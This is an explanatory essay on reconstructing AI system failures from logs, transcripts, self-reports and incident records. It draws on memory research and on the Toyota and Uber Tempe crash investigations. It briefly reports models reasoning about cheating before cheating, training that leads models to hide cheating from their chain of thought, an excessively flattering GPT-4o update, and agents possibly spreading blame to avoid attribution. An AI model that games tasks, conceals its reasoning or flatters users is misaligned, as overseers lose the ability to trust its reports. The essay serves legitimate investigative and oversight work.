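# Reconstructing AI system failures from logs, self-reports and incident records

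## What an investigator has to establish, and from what sources

Failure reconstruction means finding out what an AI system did, and why, after it has caused harm or stopped doing its job. The investigator may be an engineer at the company that built the system, the customer who ran it, or a regulator who arrives weeks later. Investigators take their methods from accident investigation and from digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers. Some researchers call the field AI forensics, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the term often means using AI to help with ordinary forensic work.

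In an invented case, an architecture firm gives an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software on its own) access to its shared drive. On a Friday afternoon, an employee asks the agent to delete the old drafts in the tenders folder. It deletes 61 files, and on Monday the firm discovers that 14 of them were signed contracts. The tool that lists files for the agent had cut every name off after 30 characters, which removed the word "signed" from the end of the contracts' names. When the employee asks what went wrong, the agent replies that it mistook the contracts for duplicates, and apologises.

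An investigator has four questions to answer. The first is which commands the agent issued, when, and which files disappeared. The second is what mechanism produced the deletion. The cut-off names are only a candidate cause. The third is why the agent and the employee acted as they did. The agent may have treated the contracts as drafts throughout, or it may have raised a doubt in its reasoning text and passed over it. The investigator also has to find out why the employee did not ask to see the list first. The fourth is where the fault originated, which includes why the supplier built a tool with a 30-character limit, whether training had rewarded finishing tasks over asking for clarification, and why the firm had switched off the confirmation step.

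Other writers divide the investigator's questions differently. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, separates what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) uses three levels, with events and mechanisms at the bottom, conditions such as a software flaw or an inattentive operator above them, and systemic factors such as production pressure at the top. Neither has a separate category for reasons. Language models call for one, because they write text that reads like a statement of their reasons, and an investigator has to decide how far to rely on it. Referring to an agent's reasons doesn't have to imply that it has a human-like mind. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes "cognitive errors" in observing, understanding,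 deciding and acting, but uses the term only to classify visible flaws in behaviour.

### The sources

| Source | What it is | Who or what creates it, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | An automatic, time-ordered record of events | Software, as each event occurs | Any kind of event that the designers did not choose in advance to write down |
| Telemetry | Measurements from a running system, such as error rates | Monitoring software, continuously | Single cases, where the software samples or averages |
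| Transcript | The full record of one agent's run: inputs, actions, results and sometimes reasoning text | The software around the model, during the run | Events outside the run, such as another program's changes to the same files |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a language model writes before it answers or acts | The model, before the answer or action | Influences on the action that never appear in the text |
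| Self-report | An AI system's statement about what it did or why | The model, during the event or when someone asks later | Whatever the model has no access to when it writes the answer |
| Operator record | Messages, tickets, alerts and device data from the people running the system | Staff and their devices, mostly during the event | What staff missed, or settled by word of mouth |
| Incident record | An account for a regulator, a database or the public | A company, official or volunteer, afterwards | What the compiler never had, or withheld |
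| Human testimony | What a participant or bystander remembers | The witness, whenever someone asks | What the witness did not notice or has forgotten |

An investigator can use a log of the agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) to establish what the agent submitted and what came back. The agent's explanation is proof only of what the agent wrote. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), which examines how far investigators can check claims about saved agent runs, uses an automated money transfer as an example. Suppose the agent cites "in-3" as its source for the destination account. An investigator can use that citation only if the preserved files show which record had that label. If they don't, a finding based on a guess is unsupported even when the guess is correct.

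An investigator also has to establish how each action relates to the user's request. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of an agent called OpenClaw, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it began on its own, and those that are indeterminate. The paper treats this sorting as interpretation because it recovers no new evidence. The deletion of the contracts would probably fall under ambiguous instruction, but an investigator who thought "old drafts" was clear could classify it differently while accepting everything in the log.

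The chain of thought is the obvious place to look for a model's reasons, and it sometimes reveals them. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that reasoned about cheating on a task in their chain of thought before they cheated. They also warn that this text does not always match the process that produced the behaviour. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. Training can reduce it, since penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating.

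A self-report is weaker still, at least when it comes after the event. On Monday the firm's agent may have access to Friday's transcript or only to the employee's question, and it will produce a fluent answer either way. Sardianos and colleagues class self-reports as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony". Self-reports can still be useful. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the tool calls an agent reports with the calls that separate software intercepted, and counting those the agent made up, left out or misdescribed. This tests the agent's account of its actions. The paper relies mainly on expert ratings to test the agent's account of its intentions. Human testimony has a similar weakness, because people reconstruct memories when they recall them.

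Much of the evidence also disappears quickly or is held by someone else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how fast it decays. The contents of the processors' memory disappear first, within or between requests, followed by the assembled text that the model received, unless someone logged it. Model weights (the numbers that training produced) and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer. So the architecture firm can save its logs and transcripts on Monday morning, but it cannot examine the model. The evidence that best explains where a fault came from is often the hardest for the injured party to get.

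Their invented case illustrates how an investigator's access to evidence affects confidence in the conclusions. A financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples and reports high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant works from its logs and reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator, who learns that the provider has since updated the model, reaches only low confidence. These confidence levels are also invented, but their order is plausible.

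### Completeness and integrity

A record is complete if it contains all the events relevant to the question, and it has integrity if it is unaltered and matches what happened. A record can have either property without the other.

Suppose the file tool writes a line for every deletion and seals each line with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the text. Matching codes are strong evidence that nobody has altered the lines. They don't show that every deletion was logged, because the agent may also have removed files through a command window that was not connected to the log. Sardianos and colleagues make the general point that tamper-evident logging proves integrity but never completeness. Numbering the entries consecutively helps, since a missing entry 418 leaves a visible gap between 417 and 419, but only for the channels that the logging software monitors.

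Hashes establish only part of a log's integrity, because an unaltered line can still be wrong. For example, a tool might write "deleted" when it sends the delete command, and the drive might then refuse the command.

Whether a log is complete also depends on what the investigator wants to know. The deletion log may fully record which files were deleted but hold almost nothing on why. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent whose log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Records may also have expired or never been kept. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored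 nothing. An investigator who finds no record therefore needs to know whether one ever existed. Sardianos and colleagues propose that, before the system starts work, the operator publish a signed list of what it will record and for how long.

### What counts as a cause

The usual test of whether something caused a failure is whether the failure would have occurred without it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this counterfactual idea its best-known form in 1973, writing that "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). On his account, if two distinct events both happened, the second depends causally on the first if the second would not have happened without the first. Accident investigators use much the same notion. In *Root Cause Analysis*, a set of definitions for engineers,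 Ladkin (2012) calls an event or condition a necessary causal factor if the failure would not have occurred without it.

To apply the test to the contracts, an investigator asks whether the agent would have deleted them if the tool had returned whole names and the request, the permissions and everything else up to that moment had been the same. The answer may be a probability, because language models commonly generate words partly at random. Lewis allowed for chance by counting something as a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. If the agent deletes the contracts nine times in ten with cut-off names and once in ten with whole names, the cut-off names are a cause. Investigators can sometimes estimate these probabilities by counterfactual replay, which means running the failed episode again with one element changed, if they still have the same model version, settings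 and files.

The test gives wrong answers when a backup cause is present. Suppose the firm runs two copies of the agent and both send the delete command at the same instant. The contracts would have been deleted even if only one copy had sent it, so the test wrongly implies that neither copy caused the deletion. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, pre-emption, one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The same would be true if the firm's agent deleted the contracts shortly before an overnight clean-up program was due to empty the tenders folder at midnight.

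A good log resolves the problem of the clean-up program by showing that it ran at midnight and found nothing to delete. Sardianos and colleagues, following a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, would hold such recorded facts fixed and ask again whether the contracts would have been lost without the agent. If the clean-up program deletes nothing and the agent is absent, the contracts survive, so the agent's command was a cause. For copies that act simultaneously, they propose removing the agents one at a time and then all together. If no single removal prevents the harm but joint removal does, the harm came from the combination, and a report can state that without picking a culprit. The researchers worry that agents might one day spread a harmful act among themselves so that none of them can be singled out as the cause.

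More often there are too many causes. The contracts would have survived if the tool had shown whole names, if the firm had left the confirmation step on, if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, or if the employee had written "unsigned drafts". They would also have survived if the managing director had happened to walk past and look at the screen. In the encyclopedia's example, a gardener and a Queen both fail to water some flowers. Both omissions pass the test, but most people name only the gardener, whose job it was. Some philosophers build expectations about whose job something is into the meaning of "cause". Lewis held that both omissions are causes and that people mention the ones relevant to their purpose.

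Ladkin tells of a cyclist who sees smoke near his house, turns round in a hurry and punctures a tyre on some nails. He uses the story to criticize a looser official definition, which counts anything that "leads to" a failure as a cause. But the smoke also passes the stricter test, because the puncture would not have happened without it.

The causes also depend on which event the investigator is explaining. A lapsed backup is one of the causes of the permanent loss of the contracts, but it has no bearing on the deletion itself. Conditions like this, which make a failure possible or more likely but are not enough to produce it, are called contributing factors.

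### The dispute over "root cause"

Many investigations end by naming a root cause, a practice Cook calls "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that complex systems have layers of defence, so a serious accident needs several faults at once, each insufficient alone, and that singling one out reflects a wish to blame something specific. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, agree that the name misleads, and they describe a hospital where it may have done harm. A patient there received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The inquiry blamed the presence of two lenses in the room and a failed double check. The hospital responded with training, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later another patient received a wrong lens that the surgeon had chosen.

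The objection is stronger for software, which may have no broken part to find. Leveson observes that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the setting where it is used. The 30-character limit, for example, worked as designed. Training can also make a fault hard to trace to a single change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the fault in combination.

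The disagreement over root causes is partly about terminology. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of Chris Johnson's handbook on accident reporting, reserves "root causes" for what threatens future safety and "causal factors" for what explains one incident. *Root Cause Analysis*, a patient-safety primer, reports proposals to say "systems analysis" instead. Ladkin keeps the term but narrowly defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no earlier cause behind it, once the analyst has applied an explicit rule for where to stop. This definition allows an accident to have several root causes, and readers can dispute the stopping rule. It seems the best of the options. Cook's account is also slightly too simple, since he holds that each small failure is necessary for the catastrophe, which is untrue when two causes would each have been enough.

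His complaint does apply to investigations that give no rule for where they stop. Peerally and colleagues, who still think the method promising, report that teams may halt at a cause of "mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation cannot or will not change. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, also makes teams more likely to stop early. The employee's failure to check the list looks careless to anyone who knows about the 14 contracts, but to the employee that Friday may have seemed like any other.

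### When two sources count as one

Agreement between sources raises confidence, but how much depends on where each source got its content. Suppose the investigator starts by giving a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that the tool cut the file names short. A support ticket from the firm's administrator then describes cut-off names. If such a ticket is nine times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the investigator multiplies the odds by nine, which brings them to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

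The supplier's incident report then describes the same thing. If the supplier's engineers examined their own server, and any mistakes they made would be unrelated to the administrator's, the report also has a factor of nine, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If the engineers copied the ticket, the report would read the same whether the ticket was right or wrong, so its factor is one and the probability stays at 50%. Partial copying would give a factor between these, such as three, which would raise the probability to 75%.

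Investigators can easily miss that several accounts of an AI incident come from the same source. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases such as the AI Incident Database draw on news articles, and a dozen articles may all go back to one company statement. If an agent rereads its transcript before explaining itself, its explanation adds little to the transcript. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* warns that agreement between readers cannot make up for evidence missing from the file. If three analysts study Friday's transcript and all conclude that the agent never saw the word "signed", the investigator has three readings of one source and still needs the tool's record of what it returned.

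## How accurately human witnesses remember

On Monday the investigator will want to know what the architecture firm's employee typed on Friday. If nobody kept the transcript, the employee's memory may be the only source. The employee may have forgotten the wording (an omission) or may clearly remember typing "unsigned drafts" when the request said "old drafts" (an error). Omissions are usually easier to deal with because the investigator knows something is missing and can look elsewhere, whereas an error can lead the investigator to stop looking.

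Memory research traditionally measured how much people could recall. Koriat and colleagues (2000) review later work on accuracy and distortion, in which memory is judged by how well a report matches what happened. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose an incident involved 40 relevant details, and an employee volunteers 10, of which 9 are right. The account is 90% accurate and 22.5% complete. If an investigator presses for more and gets another 10 details, of which 5 are right, completeness rises to 35% (14 of 40) and accuracy falls to 70% (14 of 20).

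### How an event becomes an account

A witness's memory can go wrong at several points. First, people notice only part of an event. The employee was thinking about the weekend and never looked at the file list, so questioning cannot recover what was on it. People also misjudge what they do notice. *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) cites a test in which Air Force personnel watched a moving car, knowing they would be asked its speed. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 50 mph, while the car was actually going 12 mph.

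Details then fade, and by the following month the employee may not remember whether the request came before or after a phone call. Hirst and colleagues (2015), who studied memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001, observe that people quickly forget most occasions when they heard a piece of news.

Meanwhile, the employee reads the supplier's incident report and hears colleagues talk about the cut-off names. Loftus and Palmer proposed that a memory of a complex event combines what a person perceived with what they learned afterwards, and that over time people lose track of which details came from which source. Six months later, the employee may falsely remember noticing on Friday that the names looked short.

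Finally, when someone asks for an account, the person has to assemble one, and fills gaps with general knowledge. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this by having adults retell a Native American ghost story. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) summarises his results: the adults dropped details, simplified the plot, changed the story to fit their own culture and added material to make sense of it. Similarly, an employee who usually checks the list before approving a deletion may report having checked it on Friday even if they did not.

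Inattention and fading mostly produce omissions. Merging and reconstruction produce errors, and the person who makes them usually has no feeling of guessing.

### What a question can add

Loftus and Palmer tested whether a single word in a question could change the answer. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, varying only the verb "hit" between groups. The nine students whose question said "smashed" gave an average estimate of 40.8 mph. The averages were 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

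Four of the films showed staged crashes, so the true speeds were known. The students' average estimate was 37.7 mph for a collision at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two collisions at 40 mph. The verb therefore influenced the answers more than the speed of the cars did.

This could happen without any change in memory. A student who is unsure whether to write 30 or 40 might choose 40 because the question said "smashed". Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the wording also changed what people remembered. They showed 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident, then asked 50 of them about the speed using "smashed", asked another 50 using "hit", and didn't ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass, although there was none in the film.

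| Question in the first week | Said they saw broken glass | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
| "smashed" | 16 | 34 |
| "hit" | 7 | 43 |
| No question about speed | 6 | 44 |

Students in the "smashed" group were more likely to report glass even when they had given the same speed estimates as students in the "hit" group, so the verb affected more than their speed estimates. Researchers now call this the misinformation effect, in which information a witness receives after an event becomes part of their account of it.

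The experiment doesn't quite prove that the question changed the students' memories, although it is often taken to. A student who remembered nothing about glass, but did remember that the cars had "smashed", might have inferred that there was some. The difference hardly matters to an investigator, who records a false detail either way. It matters more that the leading question made the error more common, but most people still answered correctly, and some made the error without it. In the "smashed" group, 34 of the 50 students correctly said there was no glass, while 6 of the 50 who were not asked about speed said there was.

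### Confident memories of the Challenger explosion

The students in those experiments watched films of strangers and had little reason to care. Psychologists used to think people remembered shocking events in their own lives more accurately, and called such recollections "flashbulb memories" because they seemed as fixed as photographs.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986. About 23 hours later, 106 students in a psychology class at Emory University wrote down how they had heard the news. About 32 months after that, 44 of them answered the same questions again. Neisser and Harsch (1992), in *Phantom flashbulbs*, describe a student they call RT. In 1986 she wrote that some people walked into her religion class and started talking about the explosion, and that she went to her room afterwards to watch the coverage. In 1988 she recalled that she had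 been watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on. She gave the top confidence rating to her 1988 answers about how she had heard, where she was, what she was doing and who was with her.

The researchers scored each later account against the original. A student could earn two points each for the place, the activity and the source of the news, and one more for lesser details such as the time of day. The scoring was lenient, with partial credit for close answers, but the average was still only 2.95 out of 7. Only 3 of the 44 students scored full marks, and 15 scored zero or one. Across all 44, the average confidence was 4.17 out of 5, and only 11 remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

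Many of the errors may have arisen the way RT's did. She probably did watch television with her roommate that day, but she later remembered this as the moment she first heard about the explosion. The share of students who said they learned of it from television rose from 21% in the original accounts to 45% in the later ones. Harsch, who conducted the follow-up interviews, reports that she and Neisser explained this as students retrieving a real memory from the wrong point in time.

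In the spring of 1989 she interviewed 40 of the students and tried to recover their original memories. She asked them to picture the setting, to go through the events backwards and to imagine the scene from another person's position. These methods failed, so she showed the students what they had written in 1986. Even then, no student whose account had been wrong remembered the original version. Several were astonished, and one suggested he must have filled in the first questionnaire in a rush.

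Their stories had also become stable. Of the 40 students, 32 got the same accuracy score in the interview as they had six months earlier, and students whose two later accounts were more consistent tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.565, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). An investigator who hears a witness tell the same story twice therefore learns little from the second interview, because the repeated account is not independent evidence.

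The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.29, and Harsch treats it as no relation because it was not statistically significant. That is slightly too strong, since a study of 40 people could easily miss a moderate relation. The first-day accounts were also memories, though fresh ones, and the study had no recordings to check them against. Still, students are unlikely to have invented details such as religion classes and travel agencies within a day and then remembered the truth nearly three years later.

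### John Dean's testimony and the White House tapes

The testimony of one famous witness, John Dean, can be compared with recordings. Dean had been counsel to President Richard Nixon during the Watergate affair, in which the White House tried to hide its part in a burglary at the Democratic National Committee's offices. In June 1973 he described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in such detail that some writers called him a human tape recorder. He had no notes or diary, and had used newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing and when. The committee then learned that Nixon had been secretly taping conversations in the Oval Office.

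Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. Dean said that Nixon opened the meeting of 15 September 1972 by praising Dean's work and saying he was pleased that the criminal case had stopped with a junior figure, Gordon Liddy. Dean also said he had warned that the cover-up might unravel. Neisser concluded that "hardly a word of Dean's account is true". Nixon did not say those things at the start of the meeting, and Dean had predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did compliment Dean later in the conversation, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean left that out.

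Dean remembered the first hour of the 21 March 1973 meeting much better. He had asked for the meeting so that he could brief Nixon, had prepared what he would say, and did most of the talking. Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, then joined them for another 45 minutes, and Dean forgot almost all of that part. Nixon said repeatedly during the meeting that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered this, but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and added that he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling his chair back and leaning towards Haldeman as he said it. The transcript of the earlier meeting contains no such remark.

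Dean was still right about what mattered most to the Senate. Nixon knew about the cover-up and was willing to pay for silence, and senior members of his staff went to prison for what Dean said they had done. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for this kind of memory, in which a person seems to recall one episode but is recalling what a series of episodes had in common. Investigators of technical failures could use the same distinction. An operator who says that a monitoring system gave false alarms all month may be a good source for that general pattern but a bad one for whether it gave a false alarm at three o'clock on a particular Tuesday.

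During cross-examination, Senator Howard Baker kept asking Dean for Nixon's exact words. Dean at first admitted that he had inferred that Nixon was pleased, but under pressure he began to vouch for particular phrases, and he got them wrong. He insisted several times that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more credible overall.

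Neisser is careful not to generalize too far from one witness and two meetings. He guesses that Dean, an ambitious man with an interest in his own importance, reconstructed more than most people would. The transcripts also had gaps. Dean said that Nixon had told him to sit down, and those words are not in the transcript, but Neisser points out that Nixon may have waved him to a chair, which the microphones could not have picked up.

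### Judging the past after learning the outcome

Another problem is that witnesses and investigators usually know how things turned out. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact, and for three of these groups that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

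Among students who took the test in English, those who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups. In every one, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

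Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students who were given no outcome rated it at 4.28. Similarly, someone who reads a log after a failure may see an obvious warning in a line that was one of many at the time.

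Fischhoff concedes that a higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because an outcome can teach people something real about the situation. He therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They could not set that knowledge aside, and the effect was almost as large, at 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when 94 more students tried to guess the answers of people who did not know the outcome.

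Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various events were on Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An operator who remembers doubting a system before it failed may be making the same error.

The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of attempts to repeat psychology experiments, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and an exploratory analysis that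 pooled every comparison gave only 0.12. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, has a similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may well use the same data, in which case there is only one independent failure.

Meuer and colleagues (2022) note that hindsight bias also appears in written accounts such as Wikipedia articles. Incident records are open to the same bias, because whoever compiles them also knows the outcome before starting to write.

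### The case for memory

Most of these studies set out to find distortions, so they are a poor guide to how often distortions occur. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tried to measure this by asking younger and older adults to freely recall real experiences that the researchers had controlled and could check, after delays ranging from days to years. Participants recalled less as time passed, but 93% to 95% of the checkable details they gave were correct. The team also surveyed memory scientists and other academics, who had expected much lower accuracy.

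It is unclear how to reconcile this with the Challenger students' results, but the tasks differed in ways that probably matter. The Challenger questionnaire asked specific questions about the place, the time and the people present, so students may have given answers where they would otherwise have said nothing. The scoring also depended on a few central facts, and a student who remembered the wrong scene could get all of them wrong. The students had also spent nearly three years in a country where television replayed the explosion. People seem mostly to leave things out when they choose what to report and nobody has retold the event to them. Specific questions and repeated retelling lead to more errors.

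The link between a witness's confidence and accuracy is also disputed. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on police lineups, in which a witness tries to pick out the offender, and found that under certain conditions, a witness who identifies a suspect with high confidence is usually right. The test must be the first one, the witness's memory must be uncontaminated, the suspect must not stand out from the others, the officer in charge must not influence the choice, and the witness must state a level of confidence at once. With an unfair lineup, even a very confident identification can be wrong. Wixted and Wells argue that courts in the United States go too far in increasingly accepting that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, although the Challenger results seem to support the courts.

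The two findings are compatible. The Challenger students rated their confidence after years of coverage and conversation, which had supplied much of what they were confident about. Wixted and Wells consider the first answer, given before that can happen. Their evidence comes from recognising faces, and it is less clear how well it applies to accounts of software failures. Still, it suggests that the architecture firm should interview the employee on Monday with open questions, and record how sure the employee is of each answer, before anyone shows the employee the agent's log or the supplier's explanation.

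### Drivers' accounts and event data recorders

Investigators were able to compare drivers' accounts with machine records across many crashes during a dispute over Toyota cars. In 2009 and 2010, many owners reported that their cars had sped up on their own, and some who crashed said they had been pressing the brake. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated and asked NASA engineers to look for a fault in the electronic throttle control system. Both agencies published their findings in February 2011.

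Many of the cars carried an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash. NHTSA examined 58 vehicles whose drivers had alleged unintended acceleration. In an interim count in August 2010, the recorders showed no braking at all in 35 of them. The final report likewise found that drivers had pressed the accelerator and had either not braked or braked only in about the last second. The one exception was a car whose accelerator pedal had become trapped. The data contradict the general story that drivers braked and the cars did not respond, but 35 out of 58 is not an error rate for testimony, because not every driver will have claimed to have braked.

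The drivers probably hit the wrong pedal. A driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator feels the car surge and presses harder. Afterwards the driver truthfully reports the experience of braking without slowing down. Unlike the Challenger students' errors, this one arises during the event, before there is any memory to distort. An early, careful interview would not remove it, and the driver would be confident from the start. Wixted and Wells's conditions protect a memory from later contamination, but they cannot correct what the witness misperceived.

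The recorders had weaknesses too. They saved values about once a second, and only for roughly the last five seconds before the impact. At 30 mph a car travels about 13 metres between readings, and a half-second tap on the brake could have fallen between two of them and gone unrecorded. The recorders registered the brake only as on or off, so they could not distinguish a light touch from a hard push. They could also have stored a false value for the accelerator, because that reading passed through the car's own electronics, which were under suspicion and might have corrupted it.

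NHTSA therefore needed NASA's work as well as the recorders. The recorders gave evidence about the sequence of events, and NASA's engineers looked for an electronic cause. They found no electronic fault that could explain the reports of wide-open throttles, but acknowledged that this did not prove that none existed. Neither investigation could measure what a driver was trying to do. The only evidence that a driver meant to brake is the driver's own account, even when the recorder shows that the driver's foot was on the accelerator.

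## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: the vehicle's log and the operator's account

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The car saved far more data than the Toyota recorders had, including how its software classified Herzberg at each moment. A camera also filmed Vasquez throughout the trip.

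The fullest account of the crash is a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame.

### The last six seconds

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their readings to label each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and to predict where it would go. The table below summarizes the NTSB timeline.

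| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
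| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the hold ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
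| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Vasquez brakes |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A Courthouse News story about the police file gave the speed at impact as 44 mph, which was the car's speed several seconds earlier.

The car slowed from 44.8 to 40.5 mph before the alert sounded because it was going to turn right at the next junction. An investigator who had only the logged speeds might wrongly conclude that the software had begun to brake for Herzberg.

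### What the engineers had to explain

The log alone shows when the software detected Herzberg, which labels it gave her and when the alert sounded. It also shows that the predicted path usually went back to "stationary" when the label changed. Investigators needed to know how the software worked to find out why.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical documents behind the final report, explains that the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The sensors had followed Herzberg for three seconds as she walked from the central reservation towards the car's lane when, 2.6 seconds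 before impact, the software relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted her path as if she had just appeared.

The problem came partly from the loss of history and partly from the goal the software gave to vehicles and bicycles, which was to travel along the left lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a fraction of a second of history, but it still predicted that she would travel along that lane.

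The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. But it could have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, so the wrong labels mattered a great deal. The NTSB attributes the software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, but the rules it describes connect crosswalks to goals, not labels. Investigators could therefore explain what the software did with each label much better than why it chose that label.

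The log shows that the software did no emergency braking in the last 1.2 seconds, and again the engineers explained why. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It therefore defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to increase its deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the operator at the start. If the danger remained, the software braked hard only if it could prevent the collision within those two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

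A rough calculation suggests that the limits on braking mattered more than the one-second hold. Under the second limit, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Without the hold, it would still have hit Herzberg at a speed in the low or mid 30s of miles per hour. Police found that the car could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had done so as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have needed about 21 of the roughly 22 metres available to stop. That ignores the time the brakes take to act, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

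Uber supplied both the log and most of the explanation. It gave investigators a data summary and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. The three-person group that worked on the automation report consisted of the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division, a Volvo adviser and an NTSB investigator. The NTSB could check part of Uber's data against Volvo's own recording modules in the car, which agreed with it on the car's movements. Volvo's modules did not record the labels, so investigators had to rely on Uber for that part of the record. Uber seems unlikely to have invented a sequence that made its software look so bad.

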